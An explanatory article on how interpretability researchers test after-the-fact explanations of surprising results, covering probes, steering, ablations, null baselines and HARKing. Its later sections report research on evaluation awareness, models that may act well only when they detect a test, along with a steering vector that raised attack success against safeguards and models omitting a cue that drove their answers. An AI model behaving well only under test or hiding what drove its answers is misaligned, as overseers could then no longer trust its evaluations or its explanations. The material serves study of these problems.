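# Testing after-the-fact explanations of surprising results in research on model internals

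## What is a post hoc explanation of a surprising result inside a model?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and the developers almost never know how the finished network arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out by studying model internals, meaning the weights, the components they make up, and the numbers that pass between those components while the network runs. Internals do not include the network's inputs and outputs, such as the text a chatbot receives and the text it writes back.

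A post hoc explanation is one that a researcher forms after seeing the result it explains. Researchers who study model internals often get surprising results and then try to explain them. For example, a simple classifier might read a property from a network even though nobody trained the network to track that property, or a small edit to one layer might make a chatbot rude.

The forum post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports that pushing a model's internals towards the idea of grading by machine made the model behave worse. One reader offered a typical post hoc explanation, guessing that the model, Qwen, had learned to associate the word "human" with honesty and collaboration, so that pushing away from "human" brings out roughly the opposite. That may well be right, but so far it is a guess that fits one result. Another reader ran a test, repeating the experiment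 after removing the part that two of the steering directions had in common, to see what each did by itself.

Forming explanations after the fact is a normal part of science. It becomes a problem when researchers present such an explanation as a conclusion without testing it in a further experiment. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, that conflating hypotheses with conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field. They also note that researchers usually go through several rounds of guessing and testing before they settle on an explanation, but that papers usually report only the final description.

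*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses "post-hoc" in a second sense, for any method that works on an already trained model without changing its training. By that definition, almost every tool in the field is post hoc. The sense that matters for testing concerns timing. Whatever the method, an explanation is not post hoc with respect to an experiment if the researcher wrote down a prediction from it before running that experiment.

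### The tools

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, called an activation. When a model reads "the capital of France is", the activations at the last word must come to encode what the model needs to write "Paris", but nobody can see that information by looking at the numbers.

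A probe is a simple classifier, often a single direction in activation space, that predicts a property from a model's activations. A researcher could build one for grammatical tense by collecting activations from a thousand sentences, labeling each sentence past or present, and training the classifier to predict the label. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

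Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to compute the vector is to take the average activation on texts that have some trait and subtract the average on texts that lack it. Researchers then add or subtract this vector while the model runs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes steering against a bad trait that a model had picked up in training, which reversed the personality change but also made the model less intelligent.

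In an ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as its average over ordinary text, to see what changes. If a model stops closing its brackets when one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) is ablated, then that head mattered in some way for closing brackets.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different prompt, whereas ablation deletes it. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the activation carried information that differs between the two prompts. The swap can't show what information the prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

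A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. One feature might be active only on words that begin with "e". Researchers adopted SAEs because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, though others dispute this. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rewritten using a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

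A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think carries out a behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. They then searched for the smallest part of a model that could close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and found one with 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals, one indicating where there is a quotation mark and the other whether it is double or single. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The models could still do their tasks when Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside such circuits, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuits.

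### Observation, explanation and the evidence between rivals

A paper might say that "the model represents tense in layer 12 and uses it to choose verbs". The observation behind this sentence might be that a probe on layer 12 scored 94 percent. The explanation is whatever the sentence claims beyond that score. Evidence for the explanation would have to come from an experiment that can distinguish a model that uses the tense information from one that only contains it, which a probe score can't do. Papers often fail to separate observation, explanation and evidence, so a reader who checks the 94 percent may think the claim about verbs has been checked too.

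*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity the claim is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it.

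Intervening on the system helps, but it can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of the zebra finch. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird sings again after a while. The first result alone could mean either that the region produces the song or that suddenly silencing it disturbs the downstream circuits that do. The second result shows that the disturbance was responsible.

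Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, distinguishes four properties that people ordinarily treat as one. A variable is present in the activations if a probe recovers it, attributed if a few components seem to account for its effect, and perturbable if editing its location changes the output. The fourth property is that the model causally uses the variable. Most explanations are claims about this last property, which the other three do not imply. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* includes a similar requirement in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must predict new examples and be testable by intervention. A linear probe can therefore provide only a clue to such an explanation.

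A targeted follow-up is an experiment that a researcher chooses because the explanation and at least one rival predict different outcomes. Hu and colleagues advise designing one by first stating exactly what operation the component is supposed to perform, then working out where and when an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

### An invented example: the formality vector

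The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher collects a few hundred formal texts and a casual rewrite of each, averages a chatbot's activations on each set, and subtracts the casual average from the formal one to get a "formality" vector. She adds this vector to the chatbot's activations, expecting stiffer prose. The prose does get stiffer, but the chatbot also refuses 31 in 100 harmless requests, such as how to sharpen a kitchen knife, up from 2 in 100. She concludes that formality makes the chatbot more cautious, perhaps because formal language suggests a setting where mistakes have serious consequences.

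This explanation is sensible, but there are at least two others. Perhaps any vector of that size causes refusals, because a large enough change pushes the activations out of their normal range and the model then defaults to refusing. Or perhaps most of her formal texts were documents such as terms of service and workplace rules. In that case, the vector also carries the style of policy documents, which contain many prohibitions, and that style causes the refusals.

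Trying the vector on a fresh batch of harmless requests would be a waste of time here, since all three accounts predict more refusals. These experiments would tell them apart, provided that she scales every vector to the same length:

| Follow-up | Formality triggers caution | Any vector of that size does it | The vector carries policy style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random vectors | Refusals stay low | Refusals rise | Refusals stay low |
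| Add a vector built from wedding invitations and their casual rewrites | Refusals rise | Refusals rise | Refusals stay low |
| Add a vector built from chatty pool rules and equally chatty texts about other things | Refusals stay low | Refusals rise | Refusals rise |
| Add nothing, and word the harmless requests formally | Refusals rise | Refusals stay low | Refusals stay low |

The test in the last row looks the most useful, because the researcher's account predicts a different result there from all the others. It is also the easiest to misread, since refusals may stay low only because formal wording has a weaker effect than the vector did.

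Experiments have found effects like those proposed by both rival explanations. When Anthropic tested steering with features, the model's capabilities degraded significantly outside a certain range of strengths, and the range was the same for every feature tested, so a large enough vector does damage whatever it means. For style, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a vector for conciseness, which seems unrelated to safety, raised the average success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards.

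Researchers do run the random-vector check. The forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. When Anthropic suppressed a vector tied to the model's awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Random vectors had substantially smaller effects. This is evidence against the rival explanation that any change of the same size would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show whether the vector also represented something besides test awareness.

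However, random vectors can be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence in which an "expert" endorsed a wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, the models almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue. In one model, a direction fitted to the activations recovered the cue very accurately, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. This result held in all three repeat runs.

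Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction using the same procedure but with scrambled cue labels, so that it could not encode which option the expert had named. This direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. A null baseline is a control like this one, which runs the same analysis where the claimed property cannot be present. The formality researcher could build one by shuffling her "formal" and "casual" labels before averaging and subtracting.

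### Four outcomes

An explanation has survived if it passed the follow-up test. In the invented case, it would pass if random vectors and pool rules left refusals near 2 in 100 while the wedding invitations raised them to about 30. That result would favor the researcher's explanation over two rivals, but a third that nobody has thought of yet could still turn out to be better.

The explanation is narrowed if it holds only in a weaker form. Suppose the invitations raise refusals to 12 in 100 and the pool rules account for most of the rest. Formality would then trigger some caution, but less than she said. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real dispute that ended this way. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network, and a third found both partly correct.

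An explanation is overturned when a rival explains the same evidence better, not merely when the researcher's own test finds no effect. For example, the invitations might do nothing while the pool rules reproduce the whole effect.

Everything else is undecided. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed control supports only the verdict "not established", since the model might use the variable by a route the experiment didn't test. A pass can also be inconclusive. A fourth model in the same study met the criterion on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by unequal amounts, and the design varied two things at once. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both alternative explanations.

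### When the measurement holds and the explanation fails

Anyone with the formality vector and the same chatbot could repeat the experiment and get 31 refusals in 100 every time. This would show that the researcher's result didn't come from a coding error or a lucky sample. But it wouldn't support her explanation over the rival ones, because they also predict 31 refusals.

The work that produced the quotation-mark circuit has faced a challenge of this kind. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, written in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates Gao and colleagues' main results and then presents evidence that the circuits are unfaithful to the model's "true computations". The dispute is over whether the whole model does the tasks the same way the pruned circuits do, not whether the circuits can do them. A search for the smallest set of parts that can do a task may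 find a set that the intact model does not rely on in that form.

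## Why can a false explanation fit the data so well?

The formality researcher chose her explanation after seeing 31 refusals in 100, and she would have discarded any idea that didn't predict more refusals. Her explanation was therefore bound to fit the data, whether or not it was true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little that fit supports her explanation.

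Suppose that before the experiment she would have given her explanation a probability of 0.3. If it is true, refusals were certain to rise, so the result has a probability of 1. If it is false, refusals would probably have risen anyway, because the vector's size or the policy style could have raised them, so she puts the probability of the result at 0.8. Bayes' rule divides the probability that the explanation is true and the result occurs by the total probability of the result:

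(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.86 ≈ 0.35

So a dramatic result should raise her confidence in the explanation only from 0.30 to 0.35. Suppose she then runs two of the follow-ups together and counts them as a pass only if random vectors leave refusals low and the wedding invitations raise them. Her probability of passing is 0.9 if her explanation is true and 0.2 if it is false. The first figure is below 1 because even a true explanation can fail for mundane reasons, such as a badly made vector.

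| Evidence | Probability if the explanation is true | Probability if it is false | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise to 31 in 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| She then passes the follow-up | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| She then fails the follow-up | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The ratio between the two middle columns measures how strongly a result supports her explanation. The rise in refusals was only 1.25 times as probable if her explanation is true as if it is false, while a pass is 4.5 times as probable. Even a very surprising result can have a ratio near 1, and it then gives little support to the explanation.

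The 0.3 is the least reliable of these invented numbers. If she thought of the explanation only after seeing the refusals, she has to imagine how plausible she would have found it beforehand. The refusals have already influenced her current judgment, so updating that judgment on them would count them twice.

### Presenting a guess as a prediction

Researchers can hide this problem from readers by presenting a post hoc hypothesis in a research report as if they had held it from the start. In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A post titled *The Costs of HARKing* compares a researcher who does this to a Texan who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and then shows them to his friends as proof of his aim. Kerr's survey data suggested that at least some forms of the practice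 were common, and that researchers widely regarded them as inappropriate.

If the formality researcher wrote that she had expected more refusals, her readers would assume she had a reason to expect them and had risked being wrong. They would start from a prior well above 0.3.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Kerr suspected that the harms outweigh the benefits but conceded that the question was open, and Rubin (2022), in a philosophy article also called *The Costs of HARKing*, critically reviewed the twelve potential harms that Kerr had listed. Timing seems to be only part of the problem. If the researcher had announced her prediction a month in advance, with the same prior of 0.3, the refusals would still have raised her belief only to 0.35, because the rival explanations predicted them too.

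### The analyses a researcher would have run

Many explanations are vague enough to fit several different results, and announcing a prediction helps more with this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish "fishing", where a researcher tries many analyses and reports the best, from a subtler problem that they think is the real one. In that case, a researcher runs only one sensible analysis, chosen after looking at the data, but would have chosen another, equally sensible one if the data had come out differently.

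"The Garden of Forking Paths" (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a hypothetical study of whether Democrats do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, she can say that women are more sensitive to context. She needs to run only one test, and whichever one she runs will seem to follow naturally from her theory.

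Having a hypothesis beforehand doesn't always prevent this. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could guess better than chance which side of a screen an erotic picture was about to appear on. He insisted that he had this hypothesis before the experiment, and Gelman and Loken see no reason to disbelieve him. But they point out that worse-than-chance guesses would also have fitted the theory, since arousal could have interfered with the students' precognition.

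The formality researcher could also have explained a fall in refusals. She might have said that formal language suggests a professional with a legitimate reason for asking. So perhaps the prior of 0.3 belonged to a looser idea, that formality affects caution in one direction or the other, with both equally likely. A rise in refusals then has a probability of 0.5 if the idea is true and 0.8 if it is false, so it should lower her belief in the idea from 0.30 to about 0.21, even though it seemed to confirm it.

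Noise can also make a false explanation appear to fit. Suppose a researcher looks for a property that isn't there, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. In ten independent tries, she has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^10). Neighbouring layers of a model carry similar information, so probing ten layers usually amounts to fewer than ten independent tries. If she reports all ten, she can correct for them by requiring each to pass at the 0.5% level, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%. But nobody can correct for the analyses she would have run on different data, because nobody knows how many there were. Preregistration, which fixes the analysis in advance, removes most of the freedom to adapt it to the data.

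Gelman and Loken add that multiplicity would not be a huge problem if effects and samples were large and measurements precise. A jump from 2 refusals in 100 to 31 is a large effect, and researchers who study models can often collect as much data as they want. In such cases the jump itself is probably real, but free choices in how to explain it can still lead to a false explanation.

### Explanations that could fail

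*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relies too much on intuition and too seldom states hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The paper shows how to improve a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to some feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of how a network works can't be tested, because nobody can say what would count as evidence against it. The prediction that such neurons exist can be tested, but finding some shows little unless we know how many would appear by chance, and they might exist without affecting the network's performance. It is better to predict that ablating them will make the network less accurate, because this is a causal claim that the experiment could refute.

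The strongest test of an explanation compares it with a rival that predicts a different result. If the network relies on single neurons to recognise round objects, ablating the neurons that respond to curves should make it worse at this task, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. If it relies on many neurons together, ablating a direction that combines them should do more damage than ablating single neurons. "Formality makes the chatbot more cautious" is about halfway to this standard. To meet it, the researcher would have to say in advance how refusals under the wedding invitations should compare with refusals under the pool rules.

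In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think that claims based on interventions are easier to refute than those based on the heat maps and other pictures that Leavitt and Morcos criticised, but that many are still hard to refute. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or changes the model's behaviour on one input but not on a similar one, so it is unclear what result would show that the claim is wrong.

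Leavitt and Morcos are especially wary of pictures and advise researchers to be more sceptical of a method the more intuitive it feels. One of their two case studies is the saliency map, a heat map laid over an image to show which parts led a classifier to its answer.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether several methods for making these maps depend on what the classifier has learned. In one test, the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through the layers. In another, they trained a classifier on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

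Plain gradients and the GradCAM method passed. Two other popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, kept producing the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Some methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map.

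The maps that changed least under randomisation looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no classifier. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this fooled people because edges also stand out to human viewers, so a map of edges looks like a sensible explanation whatever the network is doing.

Seven years later, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write a description of each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to pick out the words on which the feature is active. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia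 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random models.

One feature from a random model was active on the token "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting designer's company. A language model automatically described the feature as representing nouns for people or entities with authority over something. It produced this description by looking for a common meaning in a handful of examples, much as the formality researcher did.

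A random network preserves some structure that an SAE can find. Each word in the vocabulary has its own vector, and random weights scramble these vectors without making different words look alike, so features for single words can survive. When Heap and colleagues instead gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, the scores fell to near chance. They also suspect that random networks may make their inputs look more like a sum of a few features, and some of their small simulations support this.

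The average scores didn't reflect a real difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while the random models' features were mostly active on one word or a few. The gap in scores was also wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs did considerably better on trained models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learned something from trained models.

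Results like these are now nicknamed after a 2009 neuroscience study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analyses of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. Because these analyses tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, some passed by chance.

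In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They then averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

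The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, and the effect disappears after correcting for multiple tests. The random BERT, however, may well contain information about sentiment, since "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations. If so, the probe's accuracy is real, but it would be wrong to conclude that it reveals something BERT has learned.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with copies of it that have random weights, rather than with random guessing. The researcher runs the same analysis on every copy, counts how many score at least as well as the trained network, adds one, and divides by the number of copies plus one. This gives a p-value, an estimate of how often a network with random weights would do as well. With 20 copies, the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network beats all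 of them, because 1/21 is about 0.048 and 2/21 is about 0.095. A related check for probes, the control task, changes the labels and leaves the network alone.

They applied the test to sentiment probes, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed the test, and the effects were much smaller than they had seemed. For the location of places on a map, the final layers of a small Pythia model passed.

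Many positive findings fail the test, but some pass. The failure on sentiment leaves the explanation undecided and does not show that BERT has no information about sentiment. A finding fails if even one copy does as well as the trained network, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might give a different result.

### Several explanations for the same data

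Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is non-identifiability. In statistics, an unknown quantity is identifiable if different values would produce different data, so that enough data would single out the right value. If you know only that two numbers add up to ten, for example, you can't work out what they are, however many times you're told the total.

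*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search for competing explanations of networks that compute simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found multiple circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and multiple interpretations of a single circuit. Several algorithms matched a network's internals in causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network. A large model has more parts and therefore more candidate explanations, too many for anyone to list.

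Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron makes a translation model choose the Spanish masculine "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or to men, in which case the model is only following Spanish grammar. Both explanations fit the data, and more sentences of the same kind would not help tell them apart, but a sentence about a female doctor might.

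Interventions don't automatically solve the problem. If a network has two parallel routes that can each produce the behaviour, a circuit with either route alone will reproduce it. Méloux and colleagues point out that even a correct causal method may then return different explanations. Hu and colleagues note that SAE features don't provide a uniquely correct way to divide up a model's activity either.

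A well-chosen combination of interventions can sometimes show which of several explanations is right. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a motor area of the mouse brain, where neurons on both sides are active before a movement in a way that predicts it. The two sides might sustain this activity independently, redundantly, or only together. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. So either side can keep the activity going, and the connection between them lets one restore the other.

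Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers first state which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error over those questions, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that error. They also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, as clinical researchers do for trial results. That uncertainty will be large if many explanations fit equally well.

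### What a null baseline can't show

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) defends null baselines but argues that a claim also needs an independent test of its consequences.

Its first example comes from physics. A good simplified model of a complicated system should predict its own future without going back to the full system, a property called closure. A model that turns every state into zero meets this requirement perfectly, because it always predicts zero and is always right. This empty model passed a closure test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and the other five were numerical failures. When the researchers also required a simplified model to preserve certain measurements of the original system, the empty model failed every time. On a separate set of constructed systems, 47 of 72 bad models passed when closure was the only requirement. When both were required, none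 of the bad models passed and all 24 correct ones did.

The researchers found a similar weakness in a common way of comparing language models. Linear CKA measures how similar two sets of activations are. The score doesn't depend on any mapping between the models, so a researcher who takes a high score as evidence for a particular mapping would get the same score after a random rotation had ruined that mapping. A test that required only a high CKA or an accurate reconstruction accepted 12 of 20 null mappings. The researchers then changed an activation in one model, used the mapping to transfer the change to the other, and checked whether it had the same effect on the output. This test rejected all the null mappings and accepted the genuine mapping in all four configurations.

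In these cases, null baselines showed that the test was too easy to pass. The experiment on SAE features is more worrying because its test rejected all 16 null features, including random directions and scrambled versions of real features. The researchers linked each feature to its most strongly associated next token, and accepted the link if that token was more than four times as common when the feature was active as it was in general.

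They then ablated 600 of the most strongly associated features one at a time to see whether the model became worse at predicting the linked token in particular. Of the 405 features that they could compare with matched controls, 45% passed. The controls were features with similar activity that were linked to other tokens, and only 0.5% of them passed. A strong association is therefore evidence that a feature has a specific effect, but more than half of the strongly associated features compared with controls failed the ablation test.

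The features that failed the ablation test may lack the effect, or the test may often miss it. To tell which, a researcher needs a positive control, a case in which she has good reason to expect the effect. The researchers therefore built directions that should influence the prediction of a given token, then ablated them. In the smaller of two Pythia models, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the real features passed. If a real feature's effect is as easy to detect as that of a purpose-built direction, missed effects can explain only a small share of the failures. In the larger model, ablating the purpose-built directions often had the wrong effect, so a real feature's failure there is hard to interpret.

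Even a reliable test checks only one consequence of an explanation. When the researchers activated features where they are normally inactive, 65% of them had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. All these figures come from models with at most 410 million parameters.

A comparison with a null baseline can also fail a method unfairly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the random-weights test on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backprop, which had failed the test in 2018, passed this version because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random one. Perhaps it failed earlier because those images had a single prominent object, which left the method little else to highlight.

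The formality researcher would also need a positive control. If the wedding invitations leave refusals at 2 in 100, formality may not trigger caution, or her requests may be so obviously harmless that no mild push could make the chatbot refuse them. She could tell which by adding a small amount of a vector she already knows causes refusals.

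## What happened to explanations of surprising probe results?

A probe result can pass its null baseline and still get the wrong explanation. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a row of discs changes colour when the opponent traps it between two of his own. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", not the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

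Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model represented the board. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got 1.7% wrong, against 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board at all, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

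*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) kept the linear probe but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. The probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. The colour labels had hidden the pattern because the players alternate, so a direction that means "mine" corresponds to black at one move and white at the next. A linear probe for "black" can't reverse its reading every turn, as a non-linear probe can.

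Both teams also edited the model's activations to change the owner of a square, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors relative to the altered board. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and simply adding a "mine" or "yours" vector reduced it to 0.10. These results overturned the claim that the representation had no linear form but strengthened the claim that the model tracks the board. Yuan and Søgaard later reported in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout.

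The model's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the model sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computes the full board, and this becomes more common towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed the model's moves at that stage. In another post hoc explanation, Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards.

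In Othello, a short program can compute the true board from the moves, so researchers know what a correct probe should output. They have no such program for computing whether a model represents itself as being tested.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). It worries safety researchers because a model that recognised a test could behave well only during the test. Asking the model whether it is being tested may reveal the test, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for the answer in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

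They gave the model questions, such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, each followed by a "yes" or "no" answer. They built a probe for each layer by averaging the difference between the activations at the two answers. They then tested the probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from deployment. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

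The best of these probes scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and wasn't simply exploiting spurious correlations.

The comparison favoured the real probe, because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers for it using the same 400 prompts, but tried the random directions only at that layer. Test prompts also differ from users' requests in many ways besides length and special characters. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe mistook some users' maths questions for tests.

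Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the score, measured as the distance of AUROC from 0.5, rises with size according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the score by about the same factor. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because these didn't follow the trend, and pointed to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. They also found that the score of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, depended heavily on the chat template, the standard text that surrounds each message.

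*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5 it went up and down, with 0.792 at 3 billion, 0.690 at 7 billion and 0.754 at 14 billion. Two checks gave no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts. Manek also found that the best layer for the probe was near the end of most small models in these families and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek suggested that small models may rely on surface cues, while large ones may represent the distinction more abstractly.

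The probes usually did better than the models' own answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had the highest probe score of Manek's 11 models (0.873), but when Manek asked it whether each prompt came from a test, only 51% of its usable answers were right. The model may contain information that its answers don't reflect, or the probe may pick up some feature of the prompts that has little to do with testing. Both explanations predict this gap, so it doesn't favor either one.

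### Separating format from context

Test prompts usually look like tests, with lettered options and a fixed layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated context (evaluation or deployment) from format (benchmark or casual) by collecting prompts for all four combinations. For the deployment prompts in benchmark format, a language model rewrote users' requests as benchmark questions.

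Devbunova first trained a standard probe on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary chats, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If such a probe reads context, it should classify the rewritten requests as deployment. If it reads format, it should classify them as evaluation. A second probe trained on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as evaluation:

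| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines from a dialogue test | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' chat requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same kind of requests, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed format in every row. Length doesn't explain this, because the benchmark questions and chats it trained on had similar lengths. Tone doesn't either, because putting the requests into formal academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect. The 94.5% was measured after Devbunova removed answers that the language model had mistakenly added to some rewrites. Before that, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of those rewrites as evaluation, which is still far from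 the 0% that a probe for context should give.

The format explanation therefore overturned the claim that this kind of probe detects evaluation in this model. Devbunova does not conclude that models lack evaluation awareness. The result doesn't apply directly to Nguyen and colleagues' main probe, because they built it from pairs that differed only in the answer to a question. Format could still have affected that probe's score through the prompts they tested it on.

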